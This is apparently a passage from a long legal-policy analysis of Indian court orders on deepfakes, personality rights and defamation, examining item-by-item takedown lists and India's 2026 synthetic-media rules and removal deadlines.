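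She listed the case for 30 March 2026, 171 days later. The gap was 106 days in one of Rajat Sharma's suits, 113 in Vishnu Manchu's and 137 in Sadhguru's, all discussed below, and 155 in the film-maker Karan Johar's suit before the Delhi High Court (2025). With gaps this long, a temporary order that removes a critic's video a month before an election can keep it offline until after the vote.

### How the orders grew

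Vishnu Manchu, a Telugu film actor and producer, sued a YouTube channel called AreBumDum and several others in 2024 for defamation, copyright infringement and violation of personality rights. He alleged that they used AI to distort his face or put it on other bodies in videos that ridiculed him, according to BananaIP's *Telugu Actor Manchu Vishnu gets a John Doe Order*. Bhat had wanted to leave ridicule to libel law, though pasting someone's face onto another body can be much nastier than a caricature.

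On 1 October 2024, the Delhi High Court granted Vishnu Manchu an interim injunction in *Manchu Vishnu Vardhan Babu alias Vishnu Manchu v. Arebumdum & Ors*. According to Verdictum's *Balance Of Convenience Lies In His Favour*, the uploaders had 48 hours to comply before YouTube had to act, and Manchu could notify YouTube of further infringing links. The Department of Telecommunications also sent the order to every licensed internet provider, instructing them to block a website the judge had listed.

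Rajat Sharma, the chairman and editor-in-chief of the news channel India TV, went to court against both a satirist and scammers in the same year. In May 2024 he won an injunction against Ravindra Kumar Choudhary, who parodied Sharma's talk show *Aap Ki Adalat* ("Your Court") as *Baap Ki Adalat* (roughly, "Dad's Court") and India TV as "Jhandiya TV". The judge told Choudhary to drop both names and to stop using Sharma's name, photographs or videos in any capacity, including in social media posts. Read literally, the order barred him from posting any criticism that named Sharma. IPRMENTLAW's *Navigating Valid Restrictions over Free Speech* defends the order on the Jhandiya logo, which was nearly identical to India TV's, but calls the ban on "Baap Ki Adalat" a bit extreme.

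Scammers ran Facebook videos in which a fake Rajat Sharma promoted remedies for diabetes, joint pain and prostate trouble. In *Rajat Sharma & Anr. v. Tamara Doc & Ors* (2024), Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ordered Meta on 18 December to remove eleven listed links immediately and disclose who had posted them. Nobody appeared for Meta or any other defendant. Bansal barred the uploaders from exploiting Sharma's persona "for any commercial and/or personal gain, in any manner whatsoever", and allowed Sharma to report further fakes directly to Meta.

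Five months later Jaggi Vasudev, the guru known as Sadhguru, obtained a broader order with his organisation, the Isha Foundation. He too was complaining partly about real scams. One defendant ran fake news sites that reported his arrest and led readers to an investment scheme, and others used his face to sell hair products and a pregnancy book. But 37 of the 41 main defendants were YouTube channels posting spiritual talks in an AI copy of his voice. In the Delhi High Court's *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. v. Igor Isakov & Ors* (2025), Justice Saurabh Banerjee barred all of them from using his persona for commercial or personal gain "and/or" in any manner whatsoever. The "and/or" extends the ban to uses without gain, although gain was the core of the right as Bhat had defined it. Banerjee limited the ban to uses that violate Sadhguru's personality rights, but he did not explain where those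 rights stop.

He called the order a "dynamic+" injunction, which judges had used against websites streaming pirated films and series. He also called Sadhguru and the foundation "intellectual property right holders" and at one point accused the websites of streaming copyrighted content, though that was not the main complaint. The analogy with piracy is weak because every copy of a pirated film is the same, while a new video of a guru may be a scam, a tribute or a joke.

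For material posted later, Banerjee allowed Sadhguru to ask YouTube to remove within 36 hours any "false, fabricated and/or deep fake content" that did not come from him or the foundation. Content can be false without being synthetic, so a critic's documentary that Sadhguru considered false would fit these words. YouTube could raise doubts, as in Chaudhary's case. By October Google had removed additional links at his request, but the record of the October hearing does not list them.

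Part of the reasoning also seems to have come from a lawyer. Saikrishna Rajagopal, representing Rajat Sharma, argued that misrepresenting Sharma's endorsement threatened "public trust at large" and implicated "the integrity of public discourse". The same phrases appear in Banerjee's order in Sadhguru's case, where Rajagopal represented Sadhguru. No opposing lawyer contested the argument in either hearing. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, then presented the phrases as a holding of the court in a summary for a judges' forum.

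In Sadhguru's case, the question of satire came up only after the removals. According to the follow-up order of 14 October 2025 in *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. v. Igor Isakov & Ors*, X's lawyer said the company had taken down a post featuring an animated Sadhguru, but argued that the post was satire and asked not to reveal who had written it. Sadhguru's lawyer replied that the account had been promoting a product, but that he was satisfied with the removal and didn't need the name. Justice Arora, who had taken over the case, excused X from disclosing it. She never decided whether the post was satire, and it stayed down. X is a partial exception to Kaur's complaint about platforms, since it spoke up for its user and kept the user anonymous. At the same hearing, Arora told Google to try to find and remove identical or similar content with its own technology, unless it filed an affidavit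 explaining why it couldn't.

Judges have sometimes declined to widen the right. Kaur points to the actor Jackie Shroff's case, in which a Delhi judge refused a blanket injunction and protected memes and parody. In November 2025 the Delhi High Court (2025) refused to let another claimant bring videos labelled as parody into a personality-rights suit. Justice Jyoti Singh also took somewhat more care with Rajat Sharma's injunction when making it permanent on 24 August 2026. Meta and Google must acknowledge his future requests within 24 hours and act within another 36, but only after examining each complaint independently under their own policies, as Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes infringing Rajat Sharma's personality rights* (2026). The defendants had received the court papers but never filed a defence, so the court made even the permanent order without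 real argument about its limits.

### Who the claimants are

Ritwik Sharma, a law student in Punjab, tried to count these cases. He searched the legal database SCC Online for terms such as "deepfake" and "AI tools" and listed 25 orders granted up to 9 February 2026. There was one in 2023, four in 2024, nineteen in 2025 and one in early 2026. Eighteen came from Delhi, six from Bombay and one from Madras.

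Women were the claimants in four of the 25 cases (16 percent). By his count, only two claimants were not celebrities (8 percent, though the article prints 0.08 percent). One was the woman who sued over explicit images in July 2025, and she won without relying on personality rights. He argues that a right built on commercial fame is of little use to ordinary women, who are the most frequent victims of sexual deepfakes. That is plausible, given how Bhat defined the right. But women may also avoid court because of the cost or the publicity, and a list of only successful orders can't distinguish between these explanations.

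He classed four of the orders as wholly or partly about political deepfakes: those for the actor Akshay Kumar, the actor and politician Pawan Kalyan, the politician Gaurav Bhatia, and Chaudhary. The label refers to the purpose of the fake, not to whether the order suppressed criticism. A false bulletin in Chaudhary's voice, for example, can be political without criticising him. More than four orders may have suppressed criticism, because an order classed as commercial may include a critical post in its list of links.

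The table has other problems. One person coded it. It lists the National Stock Exchange as a male claimant and Ankur Warikoo's case as one without AI, though Kaur describes AI-generated videos of him promoting fraudulent investments. According to the text, two cases were decided without personality rights, but the table shows four, including a criminal case marked as irrelevant.

The search also missed some orders from 2024, including Rajat Sharma's and Vishnu Manchu's injunctions and the Delhi High Court's order in *Manchu Bhakthavatsalam Naidu alias Mohan Babu v. Phanumantu & Ors* (2024), a suit by Manchu's father. Adding these three raises the 2024 total from four to seven and cuts the growth in 2025 from 375 percent to 171 percent, though the 2025 total is probably too low as well. More people have sued since the count ended. A former vice-captain of India's one-day cricket team had a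 suit before the Delhi High Court (2026) in July, and a film actress sought an ex parte injunction in the Delhi High Court (2026) in August.

None of the deepfake cases in his search had reached the Supreme Court. He takes this as a sign that the violations were clear enough to discourage appeals. A simpler explanation is that nobody was likely to appeal, because the uploaders in these suits are usually scammers with no defence or people who can't afford a lawyer.

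Journalists bring these suits surprisingly often. Besides Chaudhary and Rajat Sharma, the news anchor Anjana Om Kashyap sued over a YouTube channel that used a misspelled version of her name, according to SCC Online's *Inside Delhi High Court order granting relief to Anjana Om Kashyap*. Viewers trust familiar news presenters, so an anchor's face is useful to anyone spreading false stories, and removing fakes of anchors protects journalism. But famous anchors can also sue their critics, as Rajat Sharma did with the satirist.

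### Whether claimants would use defamation law instead

Narrowing personality rights would not protect critics if claimants could get the same result another way. Sadhguru's Isha Foundation used defamation law against a journalist's YouTube video eleven weeks before he won his personality-rights order.

Shyam Meera Singh, who had about 1.2 million subscribers, published "Sadhguru EXPOSED: What's happening in Jaggi Vasudev's Ashram?" on 24 February 2025. He based it on what he said was an internal email between two of the foundation's office bearers. Before publishing, he asked the foundation about the email's contents. It replied that the email was fabricated, and Singh answered that he had verified it through Gmail.

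In *Isha Foundation v. Google LLC & Ors* (2025), the foundation sued in the Delhi High Court for 30 million rupees over Shyam Meera Singh's video on Isha. It asked the judge not to give Singh advance notice, arguing that he might take the video down to frustrate the case and upload it again later. Justice Subramonium Prasad agreed. On 12 March he ordered Singh, YouTube, X and Meta to remove the video, and barred the public from uploading it until the next hearing. Singh received the court papers only after the order, according to a statement on his behalf in SabrangIndia's *Delhi High Court's takedown order against Shyam Meera Singh's video on Isha*.

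Prasad watched the video and read the transcript and the correspondence, whereas Arora's order for Chaudhary relied on an oath. He also had reasonable criticisms of Singh, who had not sent the foundation the email itself or contacted the people who supposedly wrote and received it. But he concluded that the video rested on "entirely unverified material", not that it was palpably false. He cited the Bloomberg judgment only as a case that had followed older rules on ex parte injunctions, and he did not apply its stricter standard. Prasad had not heard from Singh, so he could hardly know that Singh's defence would fail.

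The next hearing, in May, brought no progress, and the court adjourned the case to 9 September with the removal still in force, according to BananaIP's *Isha Foundation Secures Interim Relief in Defamation Case, Next Hearing in September* (2025). By then the video would have been offline for about six months. The case shows that a claimant can get journalism removed before trial under defamation law, despite the Supreme Court's test. It doesn't prove that the foundation suppressed a true story, because none of these hearings settled whether the email was genuine. Bloomberg got the order against it overturned in three weeks by appealing twice, which few YouTubers can afford.

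Defamation law can also produce better-founded orders. In June 2024 Rajat Sharma sued over posts accusing him of using abusive language in a live election debate. The judge watched the original broadcast, found no abuse in it and ordered the posts removed, according to IPRMENTLAW. In January 2025 Singh had to take down an earlier video about the religious leader Gurmeet Ram Rahim Singh, but SabrangIndia reports that the judge in that case let him post a new version with a disclaimer that it drew on a trial judgment and a book.

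A defamation suit works well against a known critic and a particular video, and the foundation chose one against Singh even though a personality-rights claim looked easier in theory. A personality-rights order is more useful against dozens of anonymous accounts, because the claimant can keep adding links without showing that each one contains a false and damaging statement. A parody exception to personality rights would help satirists, but it would not have helped Singh, whose video was neither a parody nor a deepfake.

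## What Indian courts were asked to remove, item by item

Judges in these suits often attach to the order a list of links for the platforms to take down. These lists are the most direct evidence of what powerful claimants want removed, particularly when the claimant's lawyers say briefly what is wrong with each post. The lawyers have a strong incentive to make each post sound as bad as they can, so a post that sounds like ordinary mockery even in their description probably was.

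### Thirty-three links about Acharya Balkrishna

Balkrishna co-founded Patanjali Ayurved, one of India's best-known makers of herbal medicines and household goods. In March 2026 he sued unknown uploaders and several platforms over his personality rights, complaining that people were using his image and voice without permission, "including in AI-generated content". On 24 March, in *Acharya Balkrishna v. Ashok Kumar John Doe* (2026), Justice Tushar Rao Gedela of the Delhi High Court granted an ex parte injunction and attached a list of 33 entries, none of which Balkrishna's lawyers described as AI-made.

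| What the lawyers complained of | Entries |
|---|---|
| General mockery, memes, stickers and "mean" comments | 9 |
| Insults about his looks, or a suggestion that he is dyslexic | 5 |
| Vulgar or sexual insinuation | 4 |
| Stock photographs and a birthday-poster maker | 4 |
| A cancer-cure claim, "Fake Doctors" and a shared news article | 3 |
| Ridicule of his work or achievements | 3 |
| Comparisons with criminals, or jokes about drugs | 3 |
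| "False information", barely explained | 2 |

A few entries could go in more than one row, but moving them would not change the picture much.

Three of the entries matter most here. The lawyers said that one Instagram post damaged the image of Balkrishna's contribution to public health by making a derogatory remark about a "Cancer Cure", and that another placed his name "along with Fake Doctors". They also accused a Facebook page named after the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi of ridiculing Balkrishna "under the garb of sharing news article". Any of these posts may have been unfair or false. But Balkrishna sells medicine, and his claims about cancer are the subject on which the public most needs to hear from critics.

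The links also show when people posted, because X builds the time of posting into the number at the end of each link and Instagram does something similar with its codes. One of the two X posts dates from 14 September 2016. Seventeen of the 21 Instagram posts date from August 2020 or earlier, before AI image generators were widely available. Ten of those went up on 23 and 24 June 2020, as Patanjali launched Coronil, a herbal product it promoted as a cure for Covid-19. The cancer post dates from 20 March 2024, the day after the Supreme Court told Balkrishna to appear in person in a case about Patanjali's misleading medical advertisements. The timing suggests that some of what the lawyers called trolling was a reaction to Patanjali's medical claims, though it doesn't prove what any post was about.

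The dates also cast doubt on the claim of urgency. Gedela excused Balkrishna from mediation because Balkrishna wanted urgent relief. He also excused him from warning the defendants, after Balkrishna's lawyer argued that they might hide their "infringing business operations bearing the deceptively similar trademark". Somebody who posted a meme in 2020 has no business operations to hide, though the worry would be sensible about a factory making counterfeit shampoo.

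Meta's lawyer, Amee Rana, objected that the links seemed to be "pure parody or at best lampooning" and asked Gedela to consider freedom of speech. She and Google's lawyer cited Justice Bhat's judgment in the singing-doll case, with its warning about caricature. She then said Meta would comply with whatever Gedela ordered.

The judge began his answer with "Be that as it may". He wrote that "certain links" seemed derogatory, defamatory and disparaging, based on "the comments added in the compilation", which appears to mean the descriptions by Balkrishna's own lawyers. He reproduced a few examples, said that they were not "mere parody", and ordered the removal of all 33 entries. But a finding about certain links doesn't justify removing the rest, and "disparaging" is a poor test for telling parody from something worse, since almost any parody of a person disparages him.

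The injunction also covered content that wasn't on the list. Gedela barred the defendants "and all other persons" from publishing content in any format "which discloses any details pertaining the plaintiffs". Read literally, this would stop a newspaper from reporting Balkrishna's age. Presumably nobody will read it literally, but a platform that receives the order with a new link has little reason to work out what the judge meant. Some entries on the list are also open-ended. One is a page on the humour site iFunny of everything users have tagged "balkrishna", and two are search results on stock-photo sites. A platform that removed these pages would also hide any matching pictures uploaded later.

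Perhaps five of the 33 entries look like proper targets for removal. One is the birthday-poster maker, which used Balkrishna's image to sell a product. The other four are the vulgar posts, though that depends on how vulgar they were. The stock photographs are harder to judge because an agency that licenses a picture of Balkrishna at his own institute makes money from his image, but so does every newspaper that prints the picture.

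### Eighteen entries about a preacher

Six days later Gedela made a similar order for Anil Kumar Tiwari, a Hindu preacher known as Aniruddhacharya, who has 16.4 million YouTube subscribers. The list in the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kumar Tiwari Anirudhacharya v. John Doe Ashok Kumar* (2026) has 17 numbered entries and one unnumbered entry.

This time some of the material was synthetic. The lawyers described four entries as AI-generated: a video of the preacher reciting romantic verse like a disappointed lover, another of him singing a love song, a YouTube video with an AI song and thumbnail, and a clip circulating as original. A fifth entry was a face swap that put the cricketer M. S. Dhoni's face on the preacher and Virat Kohli's on a devotee, which probably nobody mistook for a real sermon.

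Two more entries concerned advertising. One account ran the preacher's clips beside text promoting an acting course in Los Angeles, and another listed a betting business as its sponsor. He has good reason to object to both, since followers might think he endorsed the course or the business. If all four AI entries could have fooled someone, six of the 18 entries were reasonable targets for removal.

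The other 11 entries are jokes, edits and imitations. Two performers, one of them an influencer with 1.6 million followers, dressed up as the preacher and imitated him. A third account dubbed his sermons over cartoons. The remaining eight used real clips or audio of him, often edited to be funny. In one, a snake representing the preacher bites a cat that ignored advice to practise yoga.

In three entries, the lawyers quoted viewers' comments as evidence of harm. One viewer had written that "these people fool others in the name of religion", and the lawyers used this criticism of preachers as a reason to remove the video that prompted it. Another viewer had told the preacher that his time was up for speaking wrongly of Kala Bhairav, a Hindu deity. The lawyers said the clip took the preacher's words out of context, which may be true, but they didn't claim the words were fake.

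The preacher's lawyers also listed "Pookie Baba", an affectionate internet nickname, among the attributes they claimed belonged exclusively to him, and said this "meme-cultural identity" had direct commercial value. It is hard to see how memes can be a valuable part of his public image and also injure it whenever someone else makes one.

Several entries covered whole accounts. One had about 257,000 followers and, according to the lawyers, posted only edited clips of the preacher. A note below that claim, in the list that Gedela attached to his order, reads "how many posts are o the plainyiff". Somebody on the legal team forgot to delete it, and apparently nobody had counted the posts before asking a judge to take them down.

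Gedela called the list "self-explanatory". He also reused two sentences from the order in Balkrishna's case almost word for word: one about "mere parody" and one saying that the claimant's "well-known, popular and well-accepted personality" tilted the balance in his favour. He allowed the preacher to report further links to Meta, X and Google, and wrote that they "shall thereupon remove" them. By contrast, the judge in Sudhir Chaudhary's case had given platforms a day to raise doubts.

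*Not All Content On Public Figures Can Be Restrained Unless Derogatory* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in April, during the actor Arjun Kapoor's suit, Gedela remarked that courts can't restrain everything said about public figures. But if courts can still restrain anything derogatory, that principle would have protected very few of the posts about Balkrishna.

### Politicians who lost most of their requests

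Other judges read the lists and left most of the posts up. In September 2025, Gaurav Bhatia, a national spokesman for India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), joined a live television debate from home wearing a kurta and shorts. The camera operator was supposed to film only his head, but viewers saw his bare thighs. Rival politicians, journalists and commentators shared the clip with jokes, some of them crude, and Bhatia sued for defamation.

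In *Gaurav Bhatia v. Samajwadi Party Media Cell* (2025), Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court thought that the posts seemed satirical and exaggerated, and that Bhatia had chosen to appear on television dressed that way. He also thought public figures should face a higher threshold for defamation because they have a platform from which to answer, so he counted Bhatia's fame against him, though Gedela would later count fame in a claimant's favour. Bansal ordered the removal of three posts he considered obscene or sexually suggestive, including one from an opposition party's media account, and wanted to hear from the other uploaders before deciding on their posts.

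The footage was real, although Ritwik Sharma's survey of deepfake cases classifies this one as a political deepfake. The only manipulated item Bansal mentioned was a morphed picture of Bhatia with a caption about rape, which a user posted after the first hearing. Google's lawyer pointed out that two of the listed YouTube videos, one of which belonged to the news organisation Newslaundry, were unrelated to the suit. Bansal might have had no warning of this if Google had not been in court or its lawyer had not opened the links.

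Raghav Chadha, a member of India's upper house of parliament, left the Aam Aadmi Party for the BJP in 2026. He then sued over what he described as a campaign of AI-generated videos and images about him. He asked for their removal within 24 hours, the uploaders' names and the right to report new links without returning to court. In the Delhi High Court's *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe* (2026), Justice Subramonium Prasad said the suit did not concern personality rights. He wrote that such a claim requires a use that would make people think the claimant had endorsed something. When he asked Chadha's lawyer about pursuing the claim, the lawyer dropped it and relied on defamation alone.

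In 2025, Prasad had ordered the removal of Shyam Meera Singh's video about the Isha Foundation without applying the Supreme Court's strict standard from the Bloomberg case. In Chadha's case, he quoted that standard at length, along with a series of older judgments in which courts told politicians not to be thin-skinned. He found that most of the 52 documents he reviewed were satire about Chadha's political decisions. He ordered the platforms to remove six and left the other 46 up.

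Prasad said he did not endorse deepfakes that harm a person's dignity, but accepted that people now use AI to express political opinions. Under that approach, a judge has to assess synthetic satire as speech, whereas in a personality-rights claim, using the person's face is itself the wrong. If the minister in the earlier example sued over the video of him stuffing banknotes into a hat, he would probably lose before Prasad and win before Gedela.

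The weakness in Bansal's and Prasad's orders is their treatment of vulgarity. Prasad removed the six documents because they were "profane and vulgar", and did not say whether any of them made a false statement. Some vulgar posts are simply abuse, and I doubt that removing the rape caption is a loss. But political satire is often deliberately obscene, like the *South Park* video of a naked President Trump, and these two orders protect it only if it is fairly polite.

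### Parody in a separate suit

Raj Shamani, a podcaster and entrepreneur, tried to include parody videos in a larger suit about fake endorsements, impersonators and chatbots, *Raj Shamani v. John Doe/Ashok Kumar* (Delhi High Court, 2025). Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora noticed that some of the videos were labelled as parody. She said Shamani should bring a separate case about parody, satire and criticism, because those uploaders would have different defences from a company that faked an endorsement. She postponed the claims against four defendants and ordered removals in six other categories.

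This is a sensible way to keep a satirist's video from being removed along with the scams, but it depends on how each video is labelled. Another YouTube channel had copied the look of Shamani's podcast and filled it with sexual jokes. That also sounds a lot like parody, but his lawyers listed the video under "obscene and derogatory content", and Arora ordered its removal.

The separation also protected the parodists less than it first appears. Arora told Google to give Shamani the account details of three of the four defendants whose cases she had just postponed. In Bhatia's case, Bansal similarly ordered X to identify 15 users, though he had ordered the removal of posts by only two of them. Bhatia could use the details only in the lawsuit, but would still learn who the users were. Prasad was more careful and ordered disclosure only for the six documents he was removing. Counting removed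 posts therefore understates how much these orders can harm a critic.

### August 2026 and the two Kapoor sisters

In August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court began making claimants sort the items they wanted removed before he would grant any relief. The first was Alakh Pandey, the teacher behind the education company Physics Wallah. According to Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, on 4 August Bhambhani told Pandey's lawyers to separate commercial uses from sexually vulgar content that went beyond satire and parody. He said libellous material belonged in neither group and might be protected speech or the subject of a different kind of claim.

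The lawyers came back the next day with three categories, having added impersonation. In the Delhi High Court's *Alakh Pandey v. John Doe(s)* (2026), Bhambhani wrote that the claimed right might be "over broad". He wanted to ensure that nobody used it to stop "dissemination of information in relation to wrongdoing" or to wipe out caricature and parody as a genre. No other judge in these cases had stated so directly the danger to speech that holds people to account. He then granted an injunction limited to the three categories.

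The vulgar category has 43 entries, of which 32 are image files on a single sticker website, with addresses that reveal nothing about the pictures. Eight more are short animations on Tenor, a GIF site owned by Google. Some of their titles contain crude words, but one is titled "happy women's day", another "break up", and a third uses a Hindi word for studying. An animation with a harmless title can still be vulgar, so this doesn't prove that Bhambhani made a mistake. But it shows that sorting links into categories protects speech only if somebody checks that each link is in the right one.

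The commercial and impersonation categories look much sounder. They consist mainly of websites offering coupon codes for Pandey's courses, a site and channel offering lectures, and accounts using his name on Telegram, LinkedIn and X. Bhambhani also restricted later additions to copies of the websites already listed. Pandey would have to swear an affidavit for each copy and apply to add it to the suit, and Bhambhani warned him of consequences for any false claim.

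Yet the order includes a traditional injunction. Bhambhani restrained the named uploaders "in terms of" two of Pandey's original requests, which cover using his name or image "in any manner whatsoever". Someone who made one vulgar sticker could reasonably wonder whether they may still criticise his teaching.

Janhvi Kapoor, a film actress, asked the Delhi High Court to order the removal of 6,884 links. In *Janhvi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (11 August 2026), Bhambhani refused a blanket order but directed the removal of the first 552 links, 8 percent of the total. He found that this material was plainly pornographic or grossly vulgar and had been published without her permission. Fast removal exists for this kind of material.

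The judge told Janhvi Kapoor's lawyers to sort the links into pornography, direct monetisation of her personality, and indirect promotion of goods and services. He left the two commercial groups for later, so he had not rejected the other 92 percent of the links. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of obscene content on Janhvi Kapoor* reported that he also declined to ban fan pages and asked the lawyers to help bring "some sanity" to personality rights.

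Her younger sister Khushi, also an actress, had the same lawyers but a different judge. Both cases came up on 11 August. Kumar reports that nobody appeared when the court called Khushi's case a second time that day, and guesses that the long hearing in her sister's case had persuaded the lawyers to ask for fewer removals. The next morning they asked the court to remove 170 links and set aside another 105 on the same numbered list. Justice Jyoti Singh of the Delhi High Court granted all 170 in *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (2026).

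More than half of the links on her list, 91 in all, lead to news-style photographs on an image-licensing site run by the media company Living Media. Her lawyers' descriptions suggest a case about obscene AI fakes and posters. The addresses of the photographs describe her at a restaurant, a café and a wedding reception. Some of the pictures date from 2019, four years before her first film, and two of the addresses credit IANS, a news agency. Another 61 links lead to a website selling posters made from photographs. The first link on the list, judging by its address, is a poster of her mother and sister. The list also contains 10 pornographic links, six pages on an AI image generator and two on a chatbot site, all of which sound like proper targets.

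Living Media had no lawyer at the hearing. Singh held that the company was exploiting Khushi Kapoor's likeness and violating copyright, and gave it 36 hours to take the photographs down. The deadline for removing the pornographic links in Janhvi Kapoor's case was three weeks. Khushi's order also bars several defendants from using her name or image for commercial or personal gain "and/or otherwise", so the ban is not limited to uses for gain.

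Little of this is accountability speech, since a photograph of an actress outside a café rarely exposes anything. But news agencies license photographs of ministers on the same kind of website, and a minister could use the same argument as Kapoor to remove pictures of himself at a party with a businessman he claims not to know.

On 13 August Bhambhani returned to a 2023 suit on behalf of Aaradhya Bachchan, granddaughter of the actor Amitabh Bachchan, over misleading information about her online. He granted nothing that day but asked three questions in the Delhi High Court's *Aaradhya Bachchan v. Bollywood Time* (2026). Is a famous family name intellectual property in itself? Does fake news about a person violate an intellectual property right, and if so, which one? Can a court treat defamation, or any other injury to reputation, as if it were an intellectual property claim?

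The third question could matter most to critics, because if the answer is no, a claimant whose real complaint is that a video damaged their reputation would have to sue for defamation and meet the Bloomberg standard, as Chadha had to. Kumar argues that "personality rights" in India is a "salad platter" of at least six separate claims, each needing different proof. He sees the August orders as the first sign of judges separating them.

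The commercial category may still lead to the removal of a lot of satire. Balkrishna's lawyers described four of their meme entries as attempts to "monetize" or profit by "monetizing" his personality. Posts like these could fall into this category unless Bhambhani defines monetisation as more than being paid for popular content.

### The hearings since September

Janhvi Kapoor's lawyers had sorted their links by 3 September, but Bhambhani couldn't hear the case because the Supreme Court had ordered him to hear another group of cases every day. The Delhi High Court's order of that date in *Janhvi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (2026) moved the hearing to 22 September and appointed the lawyer Gautam Bhatia as amicus curiae, an adviser who represents neither side. LiveLaw reported that Bhambhani appointed another amicus in a suit by the actor Vivek Oberoi, and planned to consider broad requests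 that touch on defamation or satire. These appointments partly solve the problem of absent uploaders, because someone who isn't paid by the claimant now has a reason to raise the limits of the right in court.

On 28 September Bhambhani asked in court whether using a celebrity's photograph can violate personality rights when the photographer owns the copyright (Thapliyal, 2026, *Can Using Celebrity's Image Violate Personality Rights When Copyright Vests With Photographer?*). If Singh had asked that question about the 91 photographs in August, she might have wanted to hear from Living Media first. Srivastava (2026) reported the same day, in *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*, that the court would hear three suits from 30 September to settle how far personality rights extend.

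The amicus then argued that personality rights are not a standalone claim that can support a broad order against unknown people, and that satire, memes and fan work deserve protection, as Thapliyal (2026) reported on 8 October in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*. Public reporting up to early December appears to contain no judgment on the point. Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) describes the courts as taking a narrower approach to celebrities' claims. That description fits Bhambhani, who refused Janhvi Kapoor's blanket order, but the next day a colleague in the same court granted her sister a very wide one. Until a larger bench or the Supreme Court settles the matter, a critic's protection depends heavily on which judge gets the case.

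Gedela scheduled hearings in the preacher's and Balkrishna's suits for 23 and 24 September, six months after his orders. No account of either hearing seems to be public.

### Why the lists can't give a rate

| Claimant | Put to the judge | Removed at once | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav Bhatia | Posts by about two dozen accounts | 3 posts | Left up until the uploaders could respond |
| Acharya Balkrishna | 33 entries | 33 | None |
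| Aniruddhacharya | 18 entries | 18 | None |
| Raghav Chadha | 52 documents | 6 | Left up |
| Janhvi Kapoor | 6,884 links | 552 | Deferred |
| Khushi Kapoor | 170 links | 170 | Her lawyers may press more later |

Any overall share of unjustified removals calculated from these numbers would depend almost entirely on the choice of cases. In the lists for Balkrishna, the preacher and Khushi Kapoor, the lawyers labelled 14 of 221 entries, or 6 percent, as vulgar or pornographic. Adding Janhvi Kapoor's 552 removed links raises the share to 73 percent. Neither figure describes Indian personality-rights orders in general, because nobody has drawn a random sample of them and some orders come without a readable list.

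The entries aren't comparable units either. One may be a single sticker, a search page or an account with a quarter of a million followers. The preacher's tenth entry includes 17 YouTube videos.

No trial has decided whether these posts were lawful, so the claim that too much was removed is an inference. It is a strong one for many of the posts. The preacher's lawyers described genuine clips with jokes added, and Balkrishna's described ridicule of his work. Neither legal team's descriptions included a deception that would justify the urgency. Prasad left up much harsher-sounding material about Chadha after actually reading it. The inference is weaker for the cancer post, which could have contained a serious false accusation.

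A list also records only what a judge ordered on one day. It doesn't show whether the platform complied, so some of the posts may still be online. It leaves out the links that claimants later send straight to platforms, which no judge reviews and no court file records. If claimants are more careful in front of a judge than in an email to Google, the removals on the public lists are easier to justify than the ones requested directly.

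## Government removal orders and election deepfake laws

Indian officials can send removal orders directly to platforms, and these orders are usually secret, whereas a film star who wants posts removed has to show a judge a list that the public can often read afterwards. Most of the evidence about government removals therefore comes from notices that users have published and from the few orders that came out because somebody sued. Some American states have instead passed laws against deepfakes of election candidates, and satirists and platforms have challenged those laws in open court.

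### India's rules on synthetic media

India's IT ministry announced amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The ministry defined "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and viewers could not tell the people or events in it from actual ones. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists the exclusions: good-faith editing such as colour correction, documents and teaching materials that don't create a false record, and changes that only improve accessibility, clarity or translation.

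Satire and news reporting are not on that list. Much satire doesn't need an exclusion because nobody would mistake it for footage. For example, a drawing of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in a blindfold falls outside the definition even if the artist coloured it on a computer. But the definition probably covers the realistic video of a minister stuffing banknotes into a hat.

That would not make the video unlawful. Companies that offer AI tools must label permitted synthetic media and embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer and label the post. But companies that offer AI tools must also stop users from making "deceptive portrayals of individuals or events", so whether satire is allowed depends largely on what counts as deceptive. Platforms must warn users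 that if they break the rules, their identity can be disclosed to the victim, who in a satirist's case might be the minister.

The ministry also shortened the deadlines for removal, which *IT Act & Rules*, an online guide to the amendments, sets out.

| Type of request | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Government or court order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
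| Other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour deadline covers all unlawful content, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. A cartoon's removal three hours after an order therefore doesn't show that anyone treated it as a deepfake.

The two-hour deadline exists mainly for intimate images, and victims like the woman in Delhi need it. But the underlying rule also covers electronic impersonation and "artificially morphed" images of the person complaining, whether or not they are sexual. A minister could use the rule against the banknote video without involving any government office. The platform would have less time to decide whether the video was parody than it gets to comply with a court order.

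A platform that breaks these rules can lose its safe harbour. That loss is harder to estimate in money than the maximum penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it creates a similar incentive to remove doubtful posts. Uploaders can challenge an order in a high court, but not within the deadline. In *India cracks down on satirists* (Khandekar, 2026), Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, puts the chance of getting a court to intervene in three hours at zero.

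### Two legal powers and a portal

Indian authorities use two sections of the Information Technology Act of 2000 to have posts removed, and which one they cite matters a great deal.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the order | Central ministries, chiefly the IT ministry | Federal and state agencies, including the police |
| Permitted grounds | Sovereignty, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order, or incitement to related crimes | Breach of any Indian law |
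| Safeguards | Recorded reasons and, ordinarily, a committee hearing for the uploader and platform | No equivalent hearing before removal |

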